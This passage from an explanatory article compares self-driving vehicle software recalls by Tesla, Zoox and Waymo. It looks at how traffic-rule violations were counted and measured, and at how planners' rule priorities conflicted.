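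Musk's argument is about expected harm, and he may have been right on that measure. At 2.5 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 63 centimetres of the brakes taking effect. But the tolerance relied on the software detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop gives the car and other road users more time to correct a mistake.

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the Beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that the reasons included incomplete stops and not always following speed limits. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas, into traffic violations such as running red lights (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025).

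### Zoox: 62 crossings

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software of 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they had crossed lane lines near intersections. It began investigating on August 26, when one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and temporarily stopped in front of it. By December 5, Zoox had found 62 instances of vehicles crossing the line "partially or fully, unnecessarily", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

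That is a count of events, about four a week. Zoox discussed their "frequency, severity, and root causes" with NHTSA, but the report does not give how far the vehicles went over the line or how long they stayed there. A tyre on the line and a whole vehicle in the oncoming lane each count as one event. The report also omits the distance the fleet drove, so the count can't be converted to a rate and compared with the rate for human drivers.

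Zoox described the severity of the crossings by their possible consequences. In some of them, the vehicle could stop in front of the oncoming lane, where an approaching driver might not notice it. No collisions had occurred. *Ads software error may cause vehicle to cross center line*, which reproduces the regulator's summary, describes the risk more strongly: the vehicles may "drive into or stop in front of oncoming traffic".

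The word "unnecessarily" also excludes from the count any crossings that the vehicle had a good reason to make, but the report gives no test for deciding which crossings were necessary. One of the causes it lists is a poorly executed attempt to avoid blocking cross traffic, so at least some of the 62 vehicles were trying to obey another rule. Others had mistaken vehicles for double-parked ones or had received an unexpected change of route. Zoox fixed some of the causes in November and more in a second update on December 19.

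### Waymo and the closed lanes

In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its robotaxis for driving into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, without collisions or injuries. In another case, a robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" from "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide as an interim remedy.

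Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. That summer it recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars entered construction zones 13 times, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some had driven between the cones that closed off a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo partly blames the software for "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The update changed those priorities, improved the recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they detected one.

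A similar conflict had arisen with school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some set off again too early because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and mentions 12 citations. The fix again reordered the software's priorities, so that staying stopped for the bus ranked above getting out of the way.

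That fix may not have been enough. According to The Machine Record (2026), the regulator began reviewing it in November 2026, and most of the reported incidents happened after the update.

### Frequency, depth or the bare fact

| Recall | Vehicles | Events reported | Size of the violation | What the car gained or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, stop signs, 2022 | 53,822 | none, a designed function | up to 5.6 mph | a full stop |
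| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | not given | impeding a priority vehicle |
| Zoox, lane lines, 2025 | 332 | 62 crossings | "partially or fully" | in some cases, blocking cross traffic |
| Waymo, construction zones, summer 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | "at speed" | in some cases, other hazards |
| Waymo, closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | not given | not given |

Deciding whether a violation has occurred does not seem to require measuring how bad it was. NHTSA's request for information about school buses covers passing a bus "at any time while the school bus stop arm is extended". Under that definition, a car that waits for 30 seconds and leaves one second too early counts the same as one that never slows down.

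Frequency seems to matter more in deciding how to respond to a violation. Waymo and Zoox monitored their fleets for repeated events before they filed, and California based its ban on recurrence. There is no common threshold. Eleven entries into closed lanes were enough for a recall, and so were 62 lane crossings by a much smaller fleet. Tesla's recall did not depend on a count, because every car with the software would break the rule whenever the conditions were met.

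Apart from Tesla's speed ceiling, the recalls describe how far a rule was broken only in words, and Tesla's function was recalled despite that limit. This is far stricter than the practice of the German police, who let most drivers pass at almost 20 km/h over the limit. The difference is partly practical, because the police allow for measurement errors and the cost of issuing tickets, and neither reason applies to a manufacturer that writes a violation into its software.

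For planner design, the last column of the table matters as much as the counts, because Zoox's and Waymo's cars often broke one rule to keep another. A better measure of the school-bus violation can't keep the car stationary if the software ranks avoiding an obstruction strictly above waiting for a school bus, so Waymo had to change the ranking.
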